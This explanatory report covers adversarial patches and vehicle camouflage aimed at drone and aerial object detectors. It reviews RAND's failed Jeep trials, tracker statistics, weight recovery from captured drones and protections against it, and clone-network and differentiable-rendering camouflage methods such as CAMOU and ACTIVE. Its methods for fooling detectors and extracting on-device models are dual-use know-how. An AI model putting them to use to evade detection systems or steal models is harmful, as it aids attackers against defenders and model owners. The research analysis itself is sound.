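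For the RAND report, researchers trained three detectors: one on satellite images from the xView dataset, one on overhead pictures of cars, and one on RAND's own drone photographs of a Humvee in the desert. None had a "Jeep" class, so the researchers expected them to give the Jeep a more general label, such as "car". Without patches, all three drew a box around the Jeep in most frames, though the xView detector often labeled it a building.

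The attacker had full knowledge of each detector and computed patches that maximised its error. The researchers first pasted these patches into test images digitally. The table gives each detector's mean average precision, then its mean average recall (the share of real objects it finds), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The random patches show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the image.

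| Patch | xView | Cars | Humvee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Random, 160 pixels wide | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Computed, 160 pixels wide | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.74 |
| Random, 320 pixels wide | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Computed, 320 pixels wide | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

Zhang and colleagues summarised these results as a fall in detection rates to nearly zero. That is misleading for the Humvee detector. Its recall barely moved, so it still found the Humvee, but its precision collapsed because it also reported many objects that were not there. The xView detector's precision was already low; the winning entry in a competition on the same images had scored 0.28.

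The patches worked as decoys, producing false detections within their own area and sometimes suppressing detections of real objects nearby. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledged that putting such a patch on the Jeep made little sense as a way to hide it, since false boxes would mark the same spot. They put one there anyway because a moving Jeep let them film the patch against many backgrounds. They also laid patches on the ground along its route.

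For the main tests, they printed two patches, each 4 feet (1.2 metres) square. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches interfered with the detector's boxes when the drone was low. At 100 feet (30 metres), for example, a detector might treat the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the effect disappeared. The technical paper, published six months earlier, reports finding no frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts are compatible if splitting the box does not count as working, and neither describes a patch that hid the Jeep.

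Hartnett and colleagues then looked for the cause. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced false detections, while a photograph of a blank wall produced none. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. But photographs of the Jeep with several patches attached produced no false detections, which suggested that the cause was size or lighting.

They thought size was the more likely cause. Each xView pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch computed at 160 pixels wide would be 48 metres across, about 40 times as wide as the print. The print also looks smaller from farther away. A camera directly overhead with an 84-degree field of view would show it about 43 pixels wide at 100 feet and 11 at 400 feet. In one digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its original size cancelled its effect.

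A better-prepared attacker might have had more success. The researchers' method can train a patch under random changes of size, angle and brightness, but they varied only the size, and for only one patch, which performed no better than the others. They also did not test the small, low-power networks designed for devices such as drones.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to be useful against surveillance aircraft many kilometres away. A one-way attack drone keeps getting closer until it hits, so it will pass through the range where the patches had some effect, but perhaps too late to matter. At 20 metres per second, it covers the last 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, and by then a pilot or tracker has probably already locked on.

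### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argued that a patch could not hide a moving vehicle even if it worked 99% of the time. At 30 frames per second, the rate given in an endnote, the software would still identify the vehicle correctly in one of every 100 frames, or about once every 3.3 seconds, which they considered enough to track it. The 99% figure is hypothetical, and no printed patch in the flights came close to it.

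The same endnote assumes that errors are uncorrelated, meaning that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. The average of one detection per 3.3 seconds would hold without this assumption, but the gaps between detections could be very different. If frames are independent, the chance of no detection in ten seconds is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Suppose instead that the vehicle is visible to the detector for one second at a time on average and then hidden for 99 seconds. The detector still succeeds in 1% of frames, but the chance of ten seconds without a detection is now

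0.99 × (1 − 1/2970)²⁹⁹ ≈ 90%,

where 0.99 is the chance that the vehicle is hidden at the start and 1/2970 is the chance per frame that a hidden spell ends.

The second pattern is more realistic for a painted vehicle. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe detections at nearby moments as "highly correlated" because they depend on features of the object and its surroundings that change slowly. Their tracker for road vehicles performed better once they allowed for misses that persist. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, says that errors due to how a car's surface reflects will recur from frame to frame. A pattern on a truck is also there in every frame. The Jeep flights also suggest correlated errors, since the patches' effect depended on the drone's height.

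The tracker's rules also affect how often a detector must succeed. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied trackers for self-driving cars. With common settings at 30 frames per second, a tracker starts following an object after six detections in a row and drops it after 60 misses in a row. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a detection, the probability of six in a row is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion, and the average wait would be about a thousand years.

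A tracker that accepts isolated detections would start tracking much sooner, but would also follow more false detections. Correlated errors help the standard tracker, because a vehicle that is visible for a second at a time can easily provide six detections in a row. The vehicle may still escape if it is hidden when the drone passes.

Hiding an object that a tracker already follows is harder, because the patch must cause 60 misses in a row. If it succeeds in 99% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that the 60 frames right after a detection are all misses is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack on the detector alone needs a success rate above 98% to affect the tracker's results, and they knew of no attack that achieved this.

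Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found the same gap between fooling a detector and fooling the whole system. They tested printed patterns that hide stop signs, and the most effective had a 71% success rate against its detector. In simulation, none of the patterns made a car run a stop sign at 25–35 miles per hour, because the tracker had registered the sign before the car needed to brake. When they redesigned the attacks to account for the rest of the driving system, the violation rate rose by around 70%. Their simulator, too, dropped detections at random within each distance range, so it did not reproduce long runs of misses.

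### Several scales and several sensors

Because the patches were so sensitive to size, Zhang and colleagues proposed enlarging or shrinking each image before analysis and running separate models for different scales. They thought a patch was very unlikely to fool all of them. This approach requires training extra models and doing more computation for each frame, which a small drone may not be able to spare. A less demanding option is one model that recognises targets at the smallest possible size, which would force attackers to use a larger patch. Attackers can prepare for resizing too, and *CBA* (2023) mentions a method for generating aerial patches that adapt to varying scales.

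The RAND researchers also recommended combining several kinds of sensor, because a pattern printed to fool a camera would not fool radar or a system that listens for radio signals. They did not build a combined system, but they tested software for radar images and voice recordings separately.

In the radar test, RAND simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that return radar pulses strongly and show up as bright spots. Placing one on each vehicle reduced a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, while scattering them at random had no effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, the detector recovered to 56%. The bright spots may also attract attention, and the defender can then send a camera for a closer look.

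Combining the results takes more than a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues cited the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the woman as she walked her bicycle across the road, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software also discarded her previous movements each time it changed her classification, which it did at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended keeping a continuous record of each object even when its label changes.

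They gave no price for such a system. A military that already operates radar aircraft and listening posts mainly needs software to combine their data. The maker of a cheap attack drone would have to equip it with the sensors or with a radio link, which jamming can cut.

### Whether ordinary concealment is cheaper

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They wrote that ordinary ways of hiding them can be cheaper and more practical, and are often more effective. Hartnett and colleagues illustrated this with a stop sign, which an attacker could cover with a bag instead of designing a sticker to fool a car's detector.

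The report directly compares a computed attack with ordinary methods only in a test on sound. A system for recognising speakers identified 82% of unaltered voice clips correctly. The computed attack reduced this to 70%, but adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. However, the comparison favours the ordinary methods, because the researchers borrowed the computed attack from work on speech transcription and it was not designed to fool speaker recognition.

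Hartnett and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested simple camouflage or decoys against the same camera detectors. The flights show that these particular patches hid a Jeep poorly, but not that a net would have hidden it better. A net, however, requires no knowledge of the enemy's model, and it may also fool human analysts. A computed pattern loses value once the enemy notices it and retrains the detector.

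Later work supports the finding about distance more clearly than the comparison of costs. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) found in simulation that a roof decal's success against a model that labels individual pixels fell from 69% at 19–30 metres to 4% at 50–63 metres. The decal had almost no effect on object detectors. They warned that neither their printed trials nor RAND's were large enough to measure how much less effective an attack is in reality than in simulation.

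Other researchers have had more success with printed patches. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) tested patches on and around cars, and according to Shrestha and colleagues, the attack carried over to the physical world. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also lowered a detector's scores with printed patches. RAND's failure therefore does not show that printed patches cannot work from the air.

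In the RAND report, Zhang and colleagues did not study digital attacks, in which an intruder alters image data inside the military's network, partly because someone with that access could do more destructive things. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) treats attacks on a system's AI component as high-consequence and recommends including them in security tests. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, cite the RAND report when they warn that attacks from academic research may fail in real operations. They add that hacking the AI system is often more practical than computing a pattern, if the attacker can gain access.

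## Recognition software recovered from crashed and captured drones

Smith and Ingram advise that getting into an AI system is often more practical than computing a pattern. This applies well to drones, because some land in enemy territory without exploding. A drone that recognises targets without a radio link must carry its whole neural network on board, so whoever picks up the wreck may have the network's parameters, or weights, and the computer that runs them.

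Two finds in 2026 came close to recovering a drone's recognition software. Ukrainian investigators reported reading code on the computer of a Russian Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia. Russian forces took apart a Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks. They reportedly did not get its software, though a Russian designer now says engineers have broken into it. Neither side has published any files it recovered, so most of the evidence is statements from people with an interest in the matter.

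### The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia

The fullest account is Kramer's *New York Times* investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which Meduza summarised. Kramer spoke to drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined wreckage from the 6 July strike and other attacks on the city. Some of the drones had failed to detonate and were intact.

The drones' computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars and can run a neural network on camera images. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that it was unencrypted. They found terrain images on it, which let the drone follow landmarks, and code that revealed what types of target the drone would recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

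Only the hardware has been confirmed from outside Ukraine, and the code remains an official claim. Officials showed reporters the debris of two drones, the reporters photographed the module inside each, and Nvidia confirmed that it was a Jetson Orin. Meduza points out that the article shows no wreckage from the drone that caused the deaths on 6 July. Kramer writes that this drone's target was "most likely" propane tanks, which suggests that the investigators inferred the target from the code and did not find a record of it.

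DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) argues that a chip proves only that the hardware was there, and that readable code proves what it was doing. That is right, but the case then depends on code that outsiders cannot inspect. DroneXL adds that a drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for a Jetson. This is less convincing, because matching camera images to stored terrain also takes a lot of computation, and the Molniya's module held terrain images for that purpose. The module and the missing antenna would also fit a drone that navigates by camera to a fixed point without recognising anything there.

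None of these accounts mentions the network's architecture or weights. The investigators may well have had the weights, since the drone could not have recognised anything without them. If the code was readable, the weights were probably on the same module and readable too, unless the developers had protected them separately. But class names are often stored in a short text file or a few lines of code, so investigators could have read them without examining the network. Ukraine would also have good reason not to disclose that it had a working copy.

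Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that developers had trained the system "in virtual reality". Kramer does not say how Kushnikov knew this. If it is true, a camouflage designer could make similar training images with rendering software and would need the originals less.

### Circuit boards without code

Earlier examinations produced mostly lists of parts. In June 2025, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, the country's military intelligence agency, described the V2U's electronics. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the agency found a Chinese Leetop A203 minicomputer with a Jetson Orin inside, a Sony image sensor, a rangefinder, a solid-state drive, a single GPS module, and a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator.

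The agency stated as fact that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, but only assumed that the drone navigated by comparing camera images with stored terrain photographs. It reported no code, class list or weights. The claim that the V2U runs a YOLOv5 detector comes from CSIS.

The agency was more cautious in August 2026, when Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) announced that specialists had found a Jetson Orin in the new S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, and that this "may indicate" the use of AI. The module alone can't establish much more, because the missile could use it to recognise targets, to match terrain or both.

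These publications are meant to help governments stop the supply of foreign parts, so their contents are chosen for that purpose. For example, markings on the missile's module show that it was made in March 2025, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). That date is useful for enforcing sanctions but not for designing camouflage. Because the agency publishes parts for this purpose, the absence of code from its V2U report is weak evidence that it recovered none.

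The same Jetson computer has been found in four families of Russian weapon, by DroneXL's count: the V2U, a Shahed variant, the S-71 and the Molniya. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, wrote on 3 July 2026 that Russia was using the V2U to train its neural network. He was commenting on a Molniya that had hit a Ukrainian facility with only a camera and a computer on board. If the V2U and the Molniya use the same network, software recovered from one could help people hide from the other. The shared computer is not proof that they do, because a Jetson can run any network that fits on it.

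### The captured Hornet

Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, citing Defense Express, reports that by May 2026 Russian forces had captured a Hornet, disassembled it and reverse-engineered the hardware, but did not have the proprietary software. The article doesn't name the examiners or explain why they lacked the software. The developers may have encrypted it, the drone may have erased it, the crash may have destroyed it, or the Russians may not have managed to read it yet.

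Euromaidan Press treats the missing software mainly as an obstacle to copying the drone. A camouflage designer needs much less than a working copy and can learn something from the hardware alone. The camera's sensor and lens determine how many pixels a truck covers, and the computer limits the size of the network that can process the video in real time.

The Hornet typically flies at 300 to 500 metres. Suppose it carries a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, pointing straight down from 400 metres. The image then covers

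2 × 400 × tan 30° ≈ 462 metres,

or about 4.2 pixels per metre. A truck 8 metres long is about 33 pixels long, and a painted stripe 30 centimetres wide covers little more than one pixel. A designer who knew the real camera could use this calculation to rule out patterns too fine to register at that height. Finer detail would appear later, as the drone dived.

Later Russian statements about the Hornet come mainly from Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone centre. In June, Lenta.ru's *Стало известно об «игнорировании» американскими БПЛА российских средств РЭБ* (2026) reported his claim that Russian jamming did not stop the drone because it uses optical odometry, which estimates movement by comparing successive camera images. This claim concerns navigation, and an observer could have guessed it from the drone's resistance to jamming.

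By October, Kuzyakin was dismissing the Hornet's "smart AI" as a myth, claiming that the drone uses preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition (Lenta.ru, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*, 2026). The drone could still carry a neural network, since a trained network whose weights stay fixed during flight is also a preset algorithm.

The biggest claim came on 6 December. *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Mironov, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Vesti, reports that Kuzyakin told the news agency TASS that engineers had broken into the Hornet's "brains" and put them into a "cybernetic sleep". He said the drone flew missions and found and destroyed targets in this state until the engineers understood how it worked. According to Kuzyakin, this gave them access to protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian army had used.

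Despite the odd wording, this may describe a common test in which engineers connect an autopilot's computer to a flight simulator. If Kuzyakin's team did this with the Hornet, it could choose the drone's visual input and observe the response, much as Papernot and colleagues did when they queried MetaMind. The team would not necessarily need to read the weights. The "data libraries" could be class lists, terrain maps or something else.

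Mironov gives no evidence for any of this, such as a class list, a screenshot or a software version, and Kuzyakin has an interest in making Russian engineers look capable. Still, the claim does not necessarily contradict the May report, because more than six months passed between them and Russian forces could have captured other Hornets or made progress with the first.

| | V2U | Molniya | Hornet |
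|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | Defence Intelligence of Ukraine | Ukrainian forensic team, officers and drone experts | Unnamed Russian forces, then engineers for whom Kuzyakin speaks |
| Hardware | Agency identified the main parts | Reporters photographed the module and Nvidia identified it | Reportedly disassembled |
| Code | None reported | Readable, according to officials | Missing in May, access claimed in December |
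| Class list | None reported | Target types, of which officials named propane tanks | Possibly in the "data libraries" |
| Architecture | YOLOv5, according to CSIS | None reported | None reported |
| Weights | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### What a camouflage designer could learn

A class list shows which objects a drone's network was trained to recognise. If the Molniya's network recognises only fuel pumps and propane tanks, painting trucks to defeat it would be mostly wasted effort, and a petrol station owner would do better to cover the tanks. Even then, a tanker truck might not be safe, because a detector can give an unfamiliar object the nearest label it has. One of RAND's detectors, for example, often labelled the Jeep a building.

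The list also shows which wrong labels would protect a truck. The code around the list may be even more useful, because it may contain the confidence threshold and the rule for choosing among several targets. A designer who knows the threshold is 0.7 knows how far the truck's score has to fall. But neither the list nor the threshold shows which pattern would lower the score.

For that, the designer needs a model to test patterns on. A designer who knows the architecture can train a substitute with the same structure, though this helped only modestly in RAND's small digital test. The architecture may also show how far the software shrinks each frame before analysing it. In the example above, reducing the frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels across would shrink the truck from 33 pixels to 11, and the painted stripe to less than half a pixel.

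A designer who has the weights can run a white-box attack on the drone's own network and test photographs of painted trucks on it. Paint, distance and light still cause difficulties, however. RAND's researchers had full knowledge of their detectors, but their printed patches did not hide the Jeep.

Someone who recovers a model's weights may still be unable to use them. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) reviewed and tested methods of extracting models from devices, mainly Android phones, in *SoK*. They note that someone who extracts a model may not know what input it expects or what its outputs mean. A class list partly explains the outputs. Developers also convert networks into formats designed only for running them, and a model in such a format may return scores without providing a direct way to compute the gradient.

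A drone computer that still works can be more informative than the model's weights alone, because it also runs the tracker and the rules for attacking. Wang and colleagues found that printed patterns could fool a car's detector without making the car run a stop sign. A designer who can test the drone's whole system could discover, before painting any trucks, that a pattern fools the detector but doesn't change what the drone does.

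### Keeping the model from the enemy

The simplest protection is to encrypt the stored model, which makes the file useless without the key. Decryption takes little time. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1-megabyte file on a Pixel 6 phone in 0.02 seconds. At that rate, a 20-megabyte detector would take 0.4 seconds and would need to be decrypted only once, before launch.

Many developers don't protect their models. Nayan and colleagues found about 3,000 different models in about 210,000 Android app packages. An existing tool extracted 34% of these models in readable form, or 49% when every copy of the same model was counted. The researchers suspect that developers leave models unprotected partly because most of the available tools work only with one vendor's products or one type of model. Given these figures, an unencrypted computer in an experimental drone is not very surprising.

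Encryption offers limited protection because the device must decrypt the model to use it. The model is then readable in working memory, and the key must be available too. Nayan and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found keys in the same apps as the models those keys protected, and who recovered models from memory despite three layers of encryption.

Nayan and colleagues, by contrast, did not get one complete, useful copy when they tried the memory attack on ten encrypted models. Some apps would not run their model without a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country, and it was hard to tell where a model began and ended in memory. They also had trouble reproducing many other published attacks and defences, often because the code was missing or out of date, which makes published methods harder to use for both thieves and owners.

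Someone who captures a drone does not need a bank account, but may face a different check, such as software that starts the recogniser only in flight. The "sleep" that Kuzyakin describes would be one way around such a check.

Secure hardware goes further by running the model in a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which other software cannot read. According to Nayan and colleagues, this part usually runs models slowly and has too little memory for large ones. Developers can instead keep only some of the network's layers there, but the data passing in and out may then reveal information about the model. The researchers reproduced the published examples of one such system, but it took too much manual work to set up for them to test it on the models they had collected.

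Slower processing matters on a fast drone because the drone travels farther between the frames it analyses. A Hornet cruising at 108 kilometres per hour covers 30 metres each second. If secure hardware cut its detector from ten frames per second to two, the drone would travel 15 metres between analysed frames instead of 3.

Some of the study's reassuring findings do not carry over to drones. Nayan and colleagues doubt that attacks through side channels, such as power use or memory traffic, are practical on phones, because the attacker's software has to run alongside the model or share its memory, and recording or sending out the data may expose it. They add that thousands of queries would drain the battery and might alert the owner. Someone with a captured drone can run it on mains power for as long as necessary without the owner seeing the queries. The attacks could still fail for technical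 reasons. The researchers reproduced the published results of one attack, but it did not work on the models they had taken from real apps.

To protect the model from capture, a drone can be designed to delete it, or just the key that decrypts it, when it detects a crash or tampering. A false alarm ends the mission, and a damaged drone may fail to erase anything. Developers can also keep the key in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. This works if the battery dies or comes loose in the crash, but a drone that lands softly without exploding may stay powered for some time.

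Erasure also has to be extremely reliable, because drones from the same batch usually carry the same network and the enemy needs only one copy. If erasure works 95% of the time and 20 drones come down intact, the chance that at least one still has its model is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With 100 intact drones it is more than 99%. Even 99.9% reliability would leave a risk of about 10%.

Another precaution is to load the software only for a mission, so that a drone taken from a warehouse or launch site has no model on it. The crew can also load only the classes and terrain images that the flight requires, which leaves less to recover from a wreck. But a drone that crashes near its target still carries whatever it needed to find that target.

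### How long a find stays useful

Neither side has said how often it updates its models, but Russia appears to be trying to improve its own quickly. DroneXL reports that Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, said the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes in order to fix them. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that Russia's defence ministry has built a service that gives drone developers access to data on the combat use of drones. The Ukrainian find became public seven weeks after the strike, which alerted Russian developers to the need to encrypt the next version.

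The class list can go out of date overnight. If a network can already recognize trucks but the mission software filters them out, a developer can make trucks a target by changing a setting. Adding a class the network can't recognize requires retraining, and every retraining changes the weights. The architecture probably lasts longer, because it has to suit the computer and the rest of the software.

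Suppose developers release new weights every eight weeks and the enemy captures a drone halfway between releases. If it takes two weeks to read the model and four to design a pattern and paint the trucks, the paint will be ready two weeks after the new model comes out. If releases came every six months instead, the paint would be useful for about seven weeks. Drones already in storage may keep the old model for longer, but an army that launches thousands a month will soon use them up.

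Outdated weights can still help, because a retrained network usually has the same architecture and has learned from many of the same images. The old network should therefore be a better substitute than an unrelated model. In RAND's digital test, an attacker with the architecture and training data did almost as well as one with the parameters. The new model is harder to defeat if its developers have trained it on pictures of the camouflage.

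To retrain the network to recognize camouflaged targets, Russian developers need images of them. The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas and transmitted nothing, so they could not have sent back video of targets they missed because of a camouflage pattern. Hubina reports that the V2U Ukraine examined in 2025 did have a modem, which is consistent with Beskrestnov's remark that Russia uses the V2U to train its network.

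## Vehicle camouflage designed through a copy of the detector

An army that captures a working drone might be able to show it images and record its scores without being able to read its network's weights. Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues worked under a similar restriction in *CAMOU* (2019), designing camouflage for a whole vehicle by querying an object detector without using its parameters. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), they used the game engine Unreal Engine 4 because painting real vehicles would have taken too much time and money. The detectors were Mask R-CNN and YOLOv3, both trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs.

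A pattern covering the whole vehicle stays in view as a drone circles it, whereas a flat patch on one door is out of sight when the drone reaches the other side. But the full pattern is harder to design because it has to work from every side.

### The missing gradient

Three things happen between choosing a pattern and getting a score. The designer picks the colours *c*, the game engine turns them into an image *x* of the painted vehicle, and the detector turns the image into a score *s*. To improve the pattern efficiently, the designer needs to know how the score changes with each colour. By the chain rule of calculus, this is

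∂*s*/∂*c* = ∂*s*/∂*x* × ∂*x*/∂*c*.

A detector that only answers queries does not reveal ∂*s*/∂*x*, the effect of each pixel on the score. An ordinary game engine outputs only the finished image, so it does not provide ∂*x*/∂*c*, the effect of each colour on the pixels.

CAMOU avoids the need for gradients from the rendering and the detector by using an extra neural network, called a clone network, to predict the detector's score directly from the pattern and the scene. The designer has all of the clone's parameters, so can compute its gradient instead.

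The method alternates between training the clone and using it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes adding each new pattern to the clone's training set and scoring it with the real detector under various conditions to check whether it is the best so far.

The method has to alternate between fitting the clone and testing new patterns on the detector, because a clone fitted to a few results can be wrong about untested patterns. Suppose the only adjustable part of a pattern is the brightness of one panel, from 0 to 1, and the detector gives the vehicle a score of 0.80 at brightness 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.4. A clone fitted to only these results might use a straight line and predict 0.40 at full brightness. The designer renders that vehicle, and the detector returns 0.76. With three results, the clone can fit a curve whose lowest point is 0.66, at a brightness of about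 0.63, and the designer tests that next.

Real patterns have many more numbers. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives CAMOU's best setting as a mosaic of 16 × 16 coloured cells, or 768 numbers across three colour channels. Estimating the gradient once by changing them one at a time would take 769 rendered images per view. The clone gives all 768 slopes in one calculation, though they are only as accurate as its predictions.

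This copy is much narrower than the ones Papernot and colleagues or Li and colleagues made. It only has to predict how one detector scores certain vehicles in certain scenes, and it cannot find or label anything itself. That makes it easier to train, but it also learns the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator shows paint as duller than it is, camouflage designed with the copy will suit dull paint.

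### One pattern for many views

A pattern that works in one photograph is of little use on a vehicle, so designers minimise the average score over many views:

minimise over *c*: E[*s*(*c*, *v*)],

where *v* is a combination of camera direction, distance, light and background, and E is the average over all the combinations the designer considers. The usual name for this is Expectation over Transformation. In practice, the designer draws a sample of views, averages their gradients and adjusts the pattern a little.

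A pattern with a low average score can still be detected from some directions. Suppose pattern A scores 0.3 from all ten camera directions, while pattern B scores 0.1 from eight of them and 0.9 from the other two. The method selects B because its average is lower, 0.26 against 0.30. But if the detector's threshold is 0.5, a drone circling the vehicle detects B twice on every lap and never detects A.

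Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, found this weakness in three existing methods, which tended to fail at similar camera angles. They blame the vehicle's shape and its unpainted parts, which make it easy to recognise from certain directions. Their own method keeps a running record of how well the detector does in each kind of view and practises more on the difficult ones. They show that this amounts to minimising

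*J* = *τ* ln(Σ exp(*s*ᵢ / *τ*)),

in which the highest scores count most. With *τ* = 0.1, *J* is 0.53 for pattern A and 0.97 for pattern B, so A now wins.

Lou and colleagues overstate their result when they write that this guarantees consistent robustness. Their proof uses the current score for each view, while the method uses a running average of past scores. The proof also covers only the views in the simulation. The extra practice does help, though. It lowered the average precision of six detectors on the painted car from 0.097 to 0.068.

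### CAMOU against ordinary camouflage

Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues concluded that their pattern hid a vehicle in many test cases and worked in other environments, on other vehicles and against other detectors. Their method, CAMOU, did less well in a later comparison by Suryanto and colleagues, who rebuilt it with the original clone design but aimed it at YOLOv3 and used an electric Audi in CARLA, a driving simulator. The table gives each detector's average precision for cars, in percent. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Average precision is not the share of frames in which the detector finds the car.

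| Surface | YOLOv3 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 90.67 | 92.20 | 87.84 | 94.30 |
| Random pattern | 70.01 | 79.01 | 74.41 | 69.09 |
| Naive camouflage | 60.26 | 59.48 | 58.71 | 67.21 |
| CAMOU | 59.20 | 68.02 | 67.84 | 62.31 |
| ACTIVE | 19.52 | 33.56 | 41.70 | 45.08 |

CAMOU lowered YOLOv3's precision by 31 points, but a "naive" camouflage pattern, not optimised against any detector, lowered it by 30. The naive pattern was also more effective than CAMOU against SSD and Faster R-CNN. In a separate test with different cars and scenes, YOLOv7 scored 82.67% on CAMOU's pattern and 69.62% on the naive one.

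Suryanto and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and CAMOU might have done better with a longer search or a more accurate clone. Still, RAND's desert flights lacked this comparison, and it partly supports RAND's view that ordinary concealment can match a computed pattern. The last row is evidence against that view, because ACTIVE beat the naive pattern by 41 points on YOLOv3 and by 17 to 26 points on the other three detectors.

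### Renderers that supply a gradient

ACTIVE did better partly because its gradient was calculated rather than guessed. It uses differentiable rendering, in which the software that draws the vehicle also calculates how each pixel depends on each part of the paint. *RAUCA*, a 2024 paper on the same problem, describes this as a differentiable path from the vehicle to the detector, so the designer can follow the gradient from the detector's score back to the paint.

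CAMOU queries the target detector and estimates its gradient. Later methods compute an exact gradient, which requires a detector whose parameters the designer has, so they use a public detector and rely on the camouflage also working against the target. The later approach is more practical for an army facing an unfamiliar drone because it doesn't require querying the drone's detector.

The first differentiable renderers were too simple to show how camouflage would look under realistic lighting. One method, FCA, reduced YOLOv3's precision to 52.05% in the renderer used to design it. When Suryanto and colleagues tested the same pattern in Unreal Engine, the detector's precision was 92.28%, compared with 99.57% for the unpainted car. Reflections from the metallic bodywork, which the first renderer could not reproduce, largely hid the pattern.

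*DTA* (2022) again used a learned copy, but only of the renderer. A network learns how the game engine shades different colours and supplies the gradient that the engine lacks. DTA's pattern reduced precision to 16.91% in design and 41.95% in Unreal Engine. ACTIVE improved on the approach, reducing precision to 1.28% and 7.29% respectively.

One of ACTIVE's changes is to project the pattern onto the vehicle from three directions, so that the same design fits different bodies. The researchers optimised it on five cars and tested it on five others, as well as on trucks and buses. Another change is to lower a different score. Earlier designs mostly targeted the score for "car", which could leave the box in place with a different label. ACTIVE multiplies each box's objectness score by its class confidence and lowers the highest result for any class, so that no box remains.

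Suryanto and colleagues also wrapped a 1:10 scale model of a Tesla in the pattern. YOLOv3's precision fell from 90.83% on a plain car to 8.75% on the patterned one, and YOLOv7's fell from 95.00% to 48.75%. Three other detectors had precision between 26% and 41% on the patterned car. *TACO* (2024) applied the idea to trucks, using YOLOv8 to design the pattern. The pattern reduced YOLOv8's average precision to 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only in simulation.

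### Three designs from 2026

Among the newest methods, R-PGA is for cars, while VFACamou and the Voronoi patterns from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB are for clothing. Some of these methods have been tested more thoroughly than others.

| | Designed on | Tested on | Views | Physical trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIVE | YOLOv3 | 15 models | Several distances, heights and directions | Model car, 1:10, five detectors |
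| R-PGA | YOLOv3 | 8 detectors | 5–20 metres, from level to directly overhead | Model car, 1:24, YOLOv3 only |
| VFACamou | Faster R-CNN or YOLOv8 | 8 detectors | 2–18 degrees above the horizontal | Printed clothes filmed by a drone, five detectors |
| Voronoi | YOLOv10b | Versions 9 to 12 of YOLO | People in rendered scenes and on other backgrounds | None |

R-PGA uses photographs of the real vehicle to rebuild it as a cloud of small coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. It separates the colour of the surface from the light falling on it, so the designer can try one pattern under many kinds of light. In 4,320 simulated images, some with fog or darkness, YOLOv3's average precision fell from 0.53 on the plain car to 0.02. Average precision fell to between 0.02 and 0.06 for four of the five other conventional detectors, and from 0.73 to 0.25 for the fifth.

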